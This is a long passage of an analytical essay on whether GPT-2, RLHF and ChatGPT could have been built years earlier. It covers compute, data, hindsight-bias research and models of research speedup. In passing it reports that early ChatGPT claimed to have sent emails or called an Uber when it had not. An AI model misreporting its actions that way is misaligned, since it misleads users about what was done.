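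Being told about a result may also be much less persuasive than seeing it. New Savanna's *The compute theory of everything* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Samuel Albanie, who thinks engineers come to believe in compute only when its results shock them in a subject they know well. He says this happened to many senior engineers as late as 2025. If he is right, dynomight's descendants would struggle to persuade anyone to lend them the world's fastest computer, because they would have no working model to show doubters, only a single unproven sentence passed down for a thousand years.

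### Text and software

There was easily enough text to train GPT-2 in 2005, even if the web was much smaller than in 2007. One of dynomight's readers suspected that nobody could have collected the text, in which case belief would not have helped. But Google's 2007 model learned from about 300 times as many words as GPT-2. GPT-2's 40 GB of text is roughly 7 billion words, based on the extended version of its collection that Kaplan and colleagues used, which had 96 GB or about 16 billion words.

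The text's quality is less certain. For GPT-2, OpenAI kept only pages whose Reddit links had at least 3 "karma", a score based on users' votes, and nobody in 2005 had years of such votes to filter by. But Google already ranked pages by the links pointing to them, which might have been an adequate substitute. Access was probably the larger difficulty, because a search company had the text and a weapons laboratory had the fastest computer. Outsiders could get comparable text a few years later. Buck, Heafield and van Ooyen (2014) built and released a model based on 975 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. By then, there was enough public text to train something like GPT-2.

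Software was a more serious obstacle before about 2015. Researchers now use libraries that run calculations on GPUs and derive the backward pass from the code for the forward pass, which is called automatic differentiation. Without these libraries, a programmer has to derive and write the backward pass by hand. That is manageable for one known design but slow for fifty, so missing software would have hindered the search for a method more than the final training run.

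A determined programmer could still do a lot. In 1990, for his undergraduate thesis, Dean wrote about 30 pages of C code to train neural networks on 32 processors. He tried two ways of dividing the work, giving each processor either different examples or a different part of the network. About two decades later, Google combined the same two approaches to train its cat-recognising network, since its data centres had no GPUs at the time. Dean says neural networks needed about a million times more compute than he had in 1990 before they worked on real problems, and he does not think software was what held them back.

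Better hardware can partly make up for worse software. Sutskever told Patel in 2023 that people with bigger GPUs don't need to optimise their code as much. Good tools also existed well before GPT-2. Google released TensorFlow, which OpenAI used for the first GPT, in 2015. Poor software might have delayed a GPT-2 attempted in 2005 by a few years, but it can't explain why nobody trained one in 2016.

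### Whether belief counts as an idea

Sutskever sees belief as a very important idea. He told Patel in 2023 that neural networks and backpropagation were not new, but that realising a large network trained with backpropagation could do so much was "a giant conceptual breakthrough". By the marginal test, however, missing belief is only partly a limit on ideas, because faster thinking could not have produced all of that belief.

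People could have worked out by thinking alone that predicting text is a task rich enough to require intelligence, but they needed experiments to learn how much compute it takes, because the scaling law's exponent of 0.05 had to be measured. The LessWrong post *larger language models may disappoint you* similarly argues that enthusiasts of its time knew the argument from perfect prediction was not enough, and that they based their confidence in a cleverer next model on having seen that GPT-3 was cleverer than GPT-2.

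But measuring a scaling exponent doesn't require a model the size of GPT-2. A group with a suitable design could have done it on a single gaming card in 2010. Faster-thinking researchers might have thought of this years before 2020 and used the result to estimate the loss at 10²¹ FLOP. They would still have had to guess whether a model with that loss could write useful text until somebody trained a larger one. Researchers' lack of confidence in scaling was therefore largely a limit on ideas for GPT-2, because the experiments needed to justify a first attempt required little compute. This was less so for GPT-3, since the most persuasive evidence was GPT-2 itself.

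Faster thinking would also have helped less if only the researchers had it. They would still have had to convince whoever controlled the budget or the supercomputer, and that person would have been thinking at an ordinary human pace. Sutskever and Amodei believed in scaling before most of their field did, but OpenAI still had to create a for-profit company to raise the money for it.

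## Whether RLHF and ChatGPT could have come earlier

John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT at OpenAI, thinks that with full hindsight a few people could have reached the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. He said so in a conversation that Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, published in December 2025. GPT-3.5 is the improved version of GPT-3 behind the original ChatGPT, so Schulman was describing a delay of three or four years. To show how little it might take, he mentioned nanoGPT, a compact program for training GPT-style models that Karpathy wrote alone and that runs on "one box". The wording of the remark differs between TeamDay's summary of the conversation, *John Schulman*, and its profile of him, so the details may be unreliable.

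ChatGPT needed a capable base model and a method for making it helpful. The method was mostly known by 2017 and took little compute, but the base model required a lot of compute and had not yet been developed.

### How feedback becomes training

InstructGPT followed a procedure that Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had tried on a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). In the first step, a person reads a prompt and four outputs from the model, and picks the best output. Ziegler and colleagues had first asked people to score outputs on an absolute scale, but people found it hard to score them consistently.

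The reward model, which learns from these choices, is a copy of the language model with a new final layer, so that it gives a single number r(x, y) for an output y to a prompt x. It treats the probability that a person picks output b as

P(b) = e^r(x, y_b) / Σᵢ e^r(x, yᵢ)

and training adjusts it to make the choices people really made as probable as possible. With only two outputs, a difference of 1 in reward means that the reward model expects people to prefer the better one 73% of the time.

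The reinforcement learning algorithm that then adjusts the language model is usually PPO, which Schulman invented in 2017. If it pursued the score alone, the model would drift into incoherent text that happened to score well. The quantity it maximises therefore includes a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here π is the probability the model being trained gives the output, ρ is the probability the original model gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty for differing from the original model.

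The 2019 experiments took very little compute. On the simpler tasks, the model generated 2 million short continuations and was trained on each four times. At most 88 tokens per example, this took about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly as much as training the smaller transformer of 2017.

InstructGPT was larger, but its reinforcement learning stage still took less than 2% as much compute as GPT-3's pre-training. Ouyang and colleagues add that the project, including experimental runs and human data collection, cost a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on training GPT-3. So finding a method that worked was also fairly cheap, at least once GPT-3 existed.

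The human data would not have been a serious obstacle either. Most of the prompts came from customers who were already using OpenAI's models. A team in 2018 would not have had such customers, but it could have asked contractors to write prompts. OpenAI did this at first, because few customers typed instructions to a model that didn't follow them.

### A model as good as GPT-3.5 on the chips of 2018

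Phi-3-mini, a small model that Microsoft released in 2024, provides a numerical test of Schulman's claim. It has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, so the 6ND rule gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, about a quarter of GPT-3's total. Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) compares it with a late-2023 version of GPT-3.5. Phi-3-mini averaged 69.7 on 20 tests, against 72.8 for GPT-3.5, and the two scored about the same on a test of conversation (8.38 and 8.35 out of 10). Phi-3-mini did much worse on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, with 64.0 against 85.8. A small model can store fewer facts, and Microsoft removed some from the training data, such as the results of particular football matches, to leave more capacity for reasoning.

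The best widely available chip of 2018 was Nvidia's V100, with a peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At 30% utilisation, a single V100 would have needed about 63 years to train Phi-3-mini. The table gives training times for a machine with eight V100s and for a cluster of 256.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Eight V100s | 256 V100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small chatbot, slightly better than GPT-2 | about 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 5 days | 4 hours |
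| Base model for the smallest InstructGPT (1.3 billion parameters) | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 3 months | 3 days |
| Phi-3-mini | 7.5 × 10²² | 8 years | 3 months |
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 33 years | 1 year |

The first row is nanochat, a program Karpathy released in October 2025 that trains a complete chatbot from scratch. According to Willison's *nanochat*, four hours on eight H100 chips cost about $100 and produce a model that can hold an almost coherent conversation, and twelve hours produce one slightly better than GPT-2. The figure in the table assumes that the H100s ran at 40% of their peak. One person with one machine could therefore have trained a ChatGPT-style program in 2018, but it would have been a poor one. nanoGPT and nanochat are good evidence that a very small team can write the software, but training a model to GPT-3.5's level on one 2018 machine would have taken eight years.

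The second row fits Schulman's view better. In three months, a single machine could have pre-trained the base model of the small InstructGPT that labellers preferred to GPT-3. But they preferred it mostly because GPT-3 followed instructions so badly. Even the largest InstructGPT's win rate against GPT-3 fell from 85% to 71% when GPT-3 had a few examples in its prompt.

A large company could easily have assembled a cluster of 256 V100s in 2018, given that AlphaGo Zero had already used about twice as much compute as Phi-3-mini. At the price Karpathy gives for training GPT-2, training Phi-3-mini would have cost about $3.2 million. The training would also have needed software to split the model across chips, since 3.8 billion parameters take 61 GB of memory in training and a V100 had at most 32 GB. A few people who knew exactly what to build could probably have written that software.

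But a team in 2018 could not have had Phi-3-mini's training data. Microsoft used language models to select the most educational web pages, then added text that language models had written to teach reasoning and other skills. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* credits this data for the model's quality and points out that the usual scaling laws assume a fixed source of text, which is no longer true now that strong models can help to make it. An earlier model in the series, Phi-2, matched models 25 times its size that had trained on ordinary data. No model in 2018 could have selected or written text nearly as well. The team could have replaced some of the filtering by paying people to grade a sample of web pages and training a simple program to imitate their grades, but paying people to write billions of words of exercises would have cost far more than the chips.

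A team could have got around this problem by training the teacher model first. If a model like GPT-3 was good enough to write the text, the team would have needed a year to train it on the same 256 chips and another three months to train the small model. Starting in early 2018, the team might have finished in mid-2019, but only if everything worked the first time.

The team could also have trained a model without a teacher, using other knowledge from the future. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 3.7-fold reduction in compute to the Chinchilla study, though they calculated that figure for a smaller amount of compute. The same reduction would cut GPT-3's compute to about 8.5 × 10²² FLOP, or three and a half months on the 256 chips. The result would have been a model about as good as GPT-3, trained on ordinary web text. According to Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI until early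 2021, ability improved significantly between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so this model would still have fallen short of Schulman's target.

Schulman's claim is therefore plausible if the few people had several million dollars' worth of computing and already knew in detail what the next five years of research would find. It is more plausible for 2019 than for 2018. Without the money, they could have made a chatbot that followed simple instructions but often produced nonsense.

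### Feedback with weaker models

OpenAI tried early on to combine human feedback with language models. According to Christiano, Alec Radford helped him build a prototype in mid-2017. It used LSTM language models because the transformer had not yet come out, and it did not look promising enough to scale up. Christiano then planned to have a working version by the first half of 2018, but the team did not finish its first project until 2019, partly because it had to build much of the software for large language models while other people at OpenAI were developing GPT-2.

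That first project, by Ziegler and colleagues, had mixed results. For continuing a story in a more positive or more descriptive style, 5,000 comparisons were enough. People preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 86% of the time, and 20,000 comparisons did no better. Summarising was harder. After 60,000 comparisons, the models were what the researchers call "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the article and skipped irrelevant openings. Labellers preferred these summaries to ones written by people, but not to the article's first three sentences.

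GPT-2's weakness may explain some of the copying, since a model that often gets facts wrong when it rephrases will make fewer errors if it copies. But the labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy and none to penalise copying, and some may have checked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. On one of the summarising tasks, the researchers agreed with the labellers' choices only 46% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With better instructions for labellers, a team could have got better results from the same model. In its 2020 follow-up paper, also on summarising, OpenAI improved the method enough that Christiano thought it looked ready for use in products.

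In *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Schulman told Patel in 2024 that with enough data, people might get a weak base model to do almost anything, but each skill may take a lot of effort, whereas a strong one may do the right thing with no extra training. Early versions of ChatGPT, for example, would claim to have sent an email or called an Uber. About 30 examples of the model explaining that it couldn't do such things fixed most of the problem, including for abilities the examples did not mention. GPT-2 would probably have needed far more examples and learned much less from them.

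Christiano also expected more ambitious methods, in which AI systems help people judge difficult answers, to start working on a mid-sized version of GPT-3. He now thinks he underestimated the necessary scale by about two orders of magnitude. So the available models were mainly what limited work on feedback before 2019, and developing ideas about feedback faster would have gained little without better models.

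### Whether somebody else would have done it

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano defended his research against the charge that it had sped up AI dangerously. He argued in part that others would have developed RLHF anyway once it became commercially important. Schulman's team specialised in reinforcement learning and had moved to language models after GPT-3's success, so Christiano expected that it would have found RLHF or something equally good.

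Oliver Habryka, his main critic in the comments, was not persuaded. He did not regard Schulman as an independent case, because Schulman also cared about safety and worked at the same company. Habryka wanted an example from a team at another organisation with no such connection. He said that Anthropic was the only other laboratory focused on capabilities that had set up RLHF between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Habryka gave the interval as a year and a half, but it was two and a half years, which makes his point stronger.

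The research literature supports Christiano on the method itself. Ziegler and colleagues cite a separate 2019 paper in which Böhm and colleagues also learned a reward function for summaries from human ratings and then optimised it with reinforcement learning. Other researchers had already used human ratings as rewards for translation and dialogue. With several groups so close to the idea, removing one would probably not have delayed it by many years. Habryka has the better case on the method's use in large commercial models, because nearly everyone involved had some link to OpenAI.

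They also disagreed about how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT. Christiano thought that imitating good example dialogues would have worked nearly as well, and that ChatGPT succeeded because it was a conversational assistant, was easy to try, and reached a public that had not noticed how good language models had become. Comparisons he had seen between two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, showed only modest differences. OpenAI trained the first to imitate outputs that people had rated highly, and the second with a reward model and PPO. The comparisons are weak evidence that human feedback in general made little difference, because both models used it, and the second may also have had a better base model. Another commenter had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation, and found ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out.

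Habryka later cited Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, as an example of what happens without RLHF. It behaved so badly that he called it "economically unviable". But the claim that Microsoft had not used RLHF was a guess by gwern. Someone replying in the discussion blamed poor supervised training, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that better models without RLHF did not.

If training a model to imitate human-written answers would have been nearly good enough, the invention of RLHF matters less to when ChatGPT could have appeared, and a team in 2019 could have skipped the reward model. The only technical prerequisite for this training was a model good enough to make it worthwhile.

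### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

The most avoidable delay came after May 2020, when GPT-3 was public and OpenAI had nearly finished its second paper on human feedback. The 60 petaflop/s-days of reinforcement learning for InstructGPT would have taken about six days on 256 V100s at 30% utilisation, or somewhat longer because generating text uses chips less efficiently. OpenAI published InstructGPT in March 2022 and released ChatGPT eight months later.

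OpenAI wasn't waiting for hardware in those last months either. Willison (2025) quotes a Forbes report that the company shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 to work on assistants for particular fields, and returned to it in November after those failed to catch on internally. "None of us were that enamored by it," said Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder. UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by the following January.

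OpenAI could probably have released an assistant like InstructGPT with the same computers in late 2020 or early 2021, one and a half to two years before ChatGPT. It would have been less capable than ChatGPT, and its builders might well have been even less impressed with it than they were with ChatGPT.

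## Hindsight bias in claims of earlier feasibility

Everyone who estimates how early ChatGPT could have appeared knows that it succeeded. People who know how something turned out tend to think it was easier to foresee than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. This bias is a good reason to be suspicious of claims that deep learning could have come earlier. But its size is uncertain, and knowing what happened can also make people think that nothing else could have happened.

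### The experiments of 1975

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described the classic experiments in a 1975 paper, which a medical journal reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). In one of them, students read a 150-word account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Four other groups did the same after reading one extra sentence about how the war ended. Each group got a different ending, so most of the endings were false. Students who read no ending gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, while those who read that the British won gave it 57.2%.

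Fischhoff repeated this with other events. In all 24 comparisons, people gave an outcome a higher probability if they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In a second experiment, he asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but the rise was still 9.2 points.

Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important. The account said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who thought the British had won rated the relevance of this fact 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who had read no ending rated it 4.28. Knowing about transformers may similarly make Schmidhuber's 1991 work on fast weights seem more remarkable.

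On average, learning an outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it. At that rate, someone who would have given a research plan a 20% chance of working would say 33% after hearing that it had worked. The bias is large enough to correct for, but too small to make a plan with almost no chance of working seem likely to succeed.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of attempts to repeat the work, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, though pooling all their comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. With an effect of 0.60, a person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than a person who doesn't about 66% of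 the time, compared with about 53% for an effect of 0.12 and 50% for no effect.

The two failures may come from the same experiment, because both papers also study symptoms of depression and describe the main result in nearly identical words. There is plenty of other evidence for the bias. In a 2016 article, *A Nonobvious Comparison*, the law professor Gregory Mandel cites a meta-analysis of more than 120 studies, as well as experiments on surgeons, nurses and voters. The bias very likely exists, but short passages about forgotten wars are a poor guide to how strongly it affects judgements about technology.

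### Inventions that look obvious afterwards

Patent law provides closer evidence, because courts must decide whether an invention would have been obvious to a skilled person at the time. Mandel (2006), in *Patently Non-Obvious*, reported the first experiments on how hindsight affects this decision. Law students acting as jurors read about a problem and the existing ways of dealing with it. The problems included how to teach baseball pitching without individual coaching and how to give a fishing lure a salty taste. Some students then judged whether a solution would have been obvious. Others made the same judgment after reading the solution, which was a ball with finger positions marked on it or a lure with salt mixed into the plastic.

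*Not So Obvious after All* (Lunney and Johnson, 2012) used the same design with a different invention, an inexpensive toothbrush that cleans teeth as well as floss and an ultrasonic brush do.

| Invention | Called obvious without seeing the solution | Called obvious after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseball (Mandel) | 24% | 76% |
| Fishing lure (Mandel) | 23% | 59% |
| Toothbrush (Lunney and Johnson) | 48% | 70% |

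When Mandel combined the baseball result with a repeat of the experiment, the gap narrowed but was still 37 percentage points (34% against 71%). (His 2016 article gives 54% instead of 59% for the lure.) Warning the jurors about hindsight bias made no significant difference.

Lunney and Johnson accept that seeing the solution changes people's answers, but they doubt that this is a bias. Mandel asked one group whether *a* solution was obvious and the other whether *this* solution was, which are slightly different questions. Nobody knows the right answer, either. Both patents had gone to court, where the judges split two to two on whether each invention was obvious. Lunney and Johnson suggest that people who know little about a field overestimate how hard its problems are, and that seeing the solution may correct this.

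Lunney and Johnson tried two variations on the toothbrush experiment. In one, students saw the real solution alongside three that had supposedly failed, without learning which was which. Only 38% called the real one obvious. In the other, students first tried to write down their own solution, and 58% then called the real one obvious. Lunney and Johnson think the effort made the students judge more like experts, and that 58% is close enough to 70% to suggest that hindsight does no harm.

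But 13 of the 50 students who were asked to write down a solution could not think of one or left the space blank, and seven of those 13 still called the real solution obvious. That looks much more like hindsight bias than expertise. The percentages are also somewhat unreliable, because the order of the solutions seems to have affected the answers. In the first variation, 90% of students called the first solution on the list obvious, but only 6% called the last one obvious.

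Even if hindsight makes up for ignorance, that does little to defend claims that advances in deep learning could have come earlier, because many of those claims come from people who know the field well. Mandel's 2016 comparison of patent decisions found only tentative signs that technical training reduces hindsight bias, and any reduction was slight.

### How hindsight enters the debate

A finished design contains thousands of decisions, and people who know the design easily forget that somebody had to make them. In *You Could’ve Invented Transformers*, for example, gwern calls the choice of normalisation "just an empirical matter" and leaves it to an automated search. Settling it takes experiments, and an early researcher could have run few of them. In Gundlach and colleagues' tests, moving the normalisation alone gave a 1.87-fold gain. If a design involves twenty such choices and a researcher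 gets each one right 90% of the time, the chance of getting them all right is about 12%.

Mandel describes an experiment that shows how hard it is for people to set aside what they already know. People tapped out the rhythms of well-known tunes and predicted that listeners would recognise half of them, but the listeners recognised only 3%.

Histories of successful ideas also tend to leave out how strong the competing ideas were. MIT FutureTech argues in an essay that many of the essential ideas came early. Its examples include Candide, IBM's 1988 translation system, which used a model that counted word sequences, and Elman's recurrent network of 1990. These were rival ways of modelling text at the time, though in the essay they look like successive steps towards today's models. Counting was the better choice for many years, and Google was still using it for translation in 2007. A researcher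 in 1990 could not have known which of the two would matter in 2017, and had many other ideas to choose from.

People also find it hard to forget how valuable the result turned out to be. Sergey Brin now thinks Google underinvested in the transformer, but he says this knowing how successful ChatGPT became. OpenAI had a chatbot in autumn 2022 and shelved it for a while. If the people who built it could not tell how popular it would be, an executive in 2018 was much less likely to. Fischhoff warns that after a surprise, people often blame themselves for ignoring signs that became clear only later.

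Arguments that an advance could have come earlier can rely on tools and data that only became available later. In his remark about 30 years of talking to computers, Andreessen overlooks that the models fast enough to use on Windows 98 were trained on stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Schulman's claim about matching GPT-3.5 early has a similar weakness if it depends on a small model like Phi-3-mini.

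### Treating the real date as inevitable

Hindsight bias can also count against early dates. Someone who concentrates on the fact that nobody trained GPT-2 in 2005 may conclude that it was impossible. Fischhoff's students overestimated the probability of whatever they believed had happened, and he called the tendency to see reported outcomes as inevitable "creeping determinism". Students who had read an ending gave the other endings zero probability 11.5% of the time, compared with 8.0% for students who had read none.

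Hindsight bias therefore makes an earlier invention look easy to people who are thinking about the fact that the method works, but impossible to people who are thinking about when it arrived.

People who think hardware determined when advances came are especially likely to make the second mistake. Computing has become cheaper almost continuously, so every advance arrives when computing is cheaper than ever before, whether it came at the first opportunity or ten years late. To tell which, we have to compare the date of the advance with the date when hardware became good enough. GPT-2 came out in 2019, but the hardware available to a large company was good enough by roughly 2007.

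Patent courts have long argued about what to infer when nobody did something earlier. Lunney and Johnson quote an appeals court that in 1918 called this "persuasive, though not conclusive" evidence of a real invention. The Supreme Court overturned that court's decision two years later, holding that there was no invention. Courts also ask whether people had long wanted a solution and whether others had tried and failed to find one.

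Many well-funded groups were trying to improve machine translation before 2017, and none of them had found the transformer, which is decent evidence that it was hard to find. But hardly anyone before 2018 tried to train a very large neural network only to predict text, so the lack of an earlier GPT-2 is weak evidence that it was difficult, and better evidence that few people thought it worth attempting.

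### What a fair test needs

One remedy is to look for statements from the time, because the people who made them did not know what would happen next. For example, Widrow and Lehr complained in 1990, 22 years before AlexNet, that slow computers kept neural networks small.

MIT FutureTech draws a broader conclusion from the complaint than it supports. Widrow and Lehr blamed serial computers in particular, which carry out one instruction after another. The essay inserts "a result of compute limitations" in brackets into its quotation, which makes the complaint sound more general. MIT FutureTech also chose the quotation knowing how important compute turned out to be. It would be fairer to collect all the explanations researchers gave around 1990 for their disappointing results, including the popular one about local optima, and count how often they blamed hardware.

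Recollections are less reliable than documents, even when people are honest. Fischhoff describes a study in which people estimated the chances of various events shortly before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union took place. When asked to recall their estimates two weeks to six months after the trips, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. Much of the testimony about deep learning comes from interviews recorded years later. Sutskever's emails from 2016 and 2017 are therefore better evidence of what he believed then than his later interviews, although he wrote some of them to ask for more computers.

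Methods that were easy to test but went unused for years provide evidence that depends less on anyone's judgement. The rectified linear unit, for example, was in print for about four decades before it was widely used, so we don't have to guess whether people could have thought of it. We still have to establish whether it would have been useful earlier, and it made little difference in Karpathy's rebuilt 1989 network.

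Arguments for earlier feasibility may also list only the neglected ideas that later proved good. Suppose a researcher in 1990 had a hundred ideas, most of them useless, and needed a day to test each one. Testing them all would have taken a little over three months, which is feasible. But if the good ideas worked only in pairs, testing all 4,950 pairs would have taken more than 13 years.

The best remedy for hindsight bias is to ask someone who doesn't know the answer. In *Patently Non-Obvious II*, Mandel recommends splitting the patent office's decision into two stages, which makes it possible to ask about obviousness before revealing the invention. He calls this and a similar proposal for jury trials the only known means of eliminating the effect of hindsight. Hernandez and Brown's costly experiment with scientists from outside machine learning would apply the same approach to deep learning.

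A language model could take the place of those scientists if its training text contained nothing written after a chosen date. Experimenters could train three models, on text up to 2012, 2014 and 2016, give each the translation problem as researchers understood it at the time, and see which proposed something like the transformer. If the 2012 model did, this would be strong evidence that researchers could have come up with the idea five years before anyone published it.

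Buck and colleagues' 2014 collection contains enough text to train a model with 7 billion parameters. Training on all of it would take about 4 × 10²² FLOP and cost about $43,000 at the price and speed that MIT FutureTech assumes for an H100.

Making the test fair would be harder. A model of that size might be too weak to invent anything, in which case its failure would mean little. Training it to follow instructions would require examples, probably written by people who know about transformers or by models trained on text about them. Some web pages have the wrong date. The question can also give away the answer, since asking for a translation network without recurrence supplies the transformer's main idea.

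Hindsight could also enter when the proposals are judged. If the model made a thousand proposals and a judge picked the one most like a transformer, the judge would be doing the hardest part, which is choosing among them. To avoid this, the experimenters would have to test every proposal, or make the model choose, before comparing any of them with the transformer. A thousand training runs the size of the smaller 2017 transformer's would take 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute used to train the model making the proposals.

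Researchers could also test their foresight on current methods. They could write down which of fifty untried methods they expect to work, seal the list and then run the experiments. Their success rate would directly measure how much trial and error good judgement can replace, and nobody would have to pretend not to know the results. This would also help forecasters. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), which looks back on the 1975 paper, warns that people who see few surprises in the past may encounter many in the future.

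### A checklist for early dates

Anyone who claims that something was feasible in a particular year should be able to answer a few questions. The table applies them to the claim that people could have built GPT-2 in 2005, which is stronger than dynomight's claim.

| Question | GPT-2 in 2005 |
|---|---|
| Who would have done it, and with what machine? | A nuclear weapons laboratory, using BlueGene/L for between four months and a year or so |
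| What does the claim assume they knew? | The full design, its settings, the compute required and the value of the result |
| Which of the necessary methods and tools did not exist yet? | Soft attention and the Adam optimiser (2014), convenient software (about 2015), layer normalisation (2016), the transformer (2017) |
| What would it have cost to test the alternatives? | About 25 more days on BlueGene/L for twenty designs at 1% of full size, but perhaps far more if the search went badly |
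| What did people at the time try? | Mostly counting word sequences, with hardly any attempts at very large neural networks |
| Was there an avoidable delay before the real date? | Yes, because large companies had the transformer, the text and the computers by 2017, and GPT-2 came in 2019 |

Although the hardware passes this test, the claim as a whole fails it, because a team in 2005 would first have had to discover about a decade's worth of methods with little reason to believe that the effort would succeed. The claim is much stronger for 2017, when a team would only have had to decide to train a large transformer on ordinary text.

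## Turning an early-invention estimate into a research speedup

Even if a team could have built the transformer in 2012, five years before Google did, that wouldn't show that faster-thinking researchers would speed up AI enormously. A research speedup is the factor by which the rate of progress rises when researchers think faster, so to calculate one from a five-year lead, we have to choose a starting date. If we count from 2007, reaching the transformer in 2012 instead of 2017 means progressing twice as fast. If we count from 1948, when Shannon published his work on predicting text, it means progressing only 8% faster.

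### The later of two dates

Let H be the date when hardware made an advance affordable and worthwhile, and I the date when the idea was ready. The advance arrives at the later of the two:

arrival = max(H, I)

If H for the transformer is 2012, when one laboratory's workstation could first have trained it, and I is 2017, when it was invented, then faster thinking can gain at most five years on this step, because it can bring I forward but not H.

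Suppose people had needed ten years of thought to find the design, starting in 2007. If they had thought twice as fast, they would have found it in 2012, just as the hardware became good enough. If they had thought ten times as fast, they would have found it in 2008 and waited four years for the hardware. Either way they gain five years, so thinking more than twice as fast doesn't help on this step.

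The limit depends on whose hardware we mean. A large company could have trained the transformer by 2005 and a national laboratory by 2002, which raises the limit to 12 or 15 years. The limit also depends on what counts as a ready idea. Researchers had published the RLHF method by 2017, and GPT-3 appeared in May 2020, but InstructGPT appeared only in March 2022. For the formula to fit, the idea date, I, has to include the time people took to decide that the idea was worth pursuing and to make it work. Faster thinking would have shortened only part of that time.

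### Thinking time and waiting time

Researchers took about three years to get from attention in translation networks (2014) to the transformer (2017). Suppose they spent 60% of that time thinking and 40% running experiments and waiting for the results. If they had thought ten times faster, the thinking would have taken 0.18 years instead of 1.8, but the experiments would still have taken 1.2 years. The whole step would have taken 1.38 years instead of 3, a speedup of 2.2. The transformer would then have arrived around the middle of 2015, well after the hardware was ready.

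"Thinking ten times faster" here covers everything researchers do themselves, including writing code and holding meetings. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which discusses one of Anthropic's models, calls this "serial labor acceleration". In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) imagines researchers in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside. The computers stay outside, so a one-week training run would seem to the researchers to take ten weeks.

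If f is the share of time spent thinking and k is how many times faster the thinking becomes, the general formula is

speedup = 1 / (1 − f + f/k)

The answer depends heavily on f, which nobody has measured.

| Share of time spent thinking | Length of the step with tenfold thinking | Speedup | Limit for infinitely fast thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5 years | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.9 years | 1.6 | 1.7 |
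| 60% | 1.4 years | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 10 months | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 5 months | 6.9 | 20 |

Thomas Kwa of METR, which evaluates AI systems, applies similar reasoning to AI coding tools. If researchers spend half their time on other work they can't skip, faster coding can at most double their output.

Some evidence suggests that thinking took up more than 60% of the time for the transformer. The published experiments needed only about three weeks of machine time, or 2% of the three years. Even if unpublished failures made the total ten times larger, machine time would be 19% of the three years, and speeding up the thinking tenfold would have made the research about 3.7 times faster. But the team also learned from other people's experiments, which took time as well. Waiting for papers to come out or for managers to approve projects probably took up some of the three years too.

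The waiting time might not stay fixed either. With more time to think between experiments, researchers could choose experiments better and catch more mistakes before running them. If this halved the 1.2-year wait, the step would take 0.78 years and the speedup would be 3.8.

### Catching up once

AI progress is a chain of advances, and the speedup that faster thinking gives one advance may not carry over to the next. The table below uses hypothetical dates and leaves out experiments for simplicity. Hardware becomes good enough for a new advance every three years, and each idea takes three years of ordinary thought after the previous one. In the last column, researchers start thinking ten times faster at the beginning of 2014.

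| Advance | Hardware ready | Arrival with ordinary thinking | Arrival with tenfold thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2012 | 2017 | April 2014 |
| Second | 2015 | 2020 | 2015 |
| Third | 2018 | 2023 | 2018 |
| Fourth | 2021 | 2026 | 2021 |
| Fifth | 2024 | 2029 | 2024 |

The faster researchers catch up with the hardware within a year. After that they produce one advance every three years, as before, because each new idea has to wait for hardware that can run it. Their lead over the ordinary researchers stays at five years.

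Measuring this over a short period would badly overestimate the lasting effect. The first two advances take one year instead of six, which looks like a sixfold speedup, but the speedup falls to 1.5 over five advances and 1.09 over twenty.

Real data rarely cover enough time to tell a one-off gain from a lasting one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. On that scale, progress at the frontier sped up from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in about April 2024, a few months before the first reasoning models came out. Reasoning models may have produced a one-off gain by clearing a backlog of things that existing hardware could already do, or they may have started a faster trend. The acceleration itself is also somewhat uncertain, because the same method detected one in 38% of simulated histories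 that contained none.

The field can keep advancing faster than hardware improves if new ideas reduce the compute that later advances need, because this brings H forward. Computing per dollar improves only about 1.3-fold a year, so an idea that cuts the necessary compute to a third saves a group with a fixed budget about four years of waiting for cheaper chips. Faster thinkers would find such ideas sooner, unless finding them also takes bigger machines.

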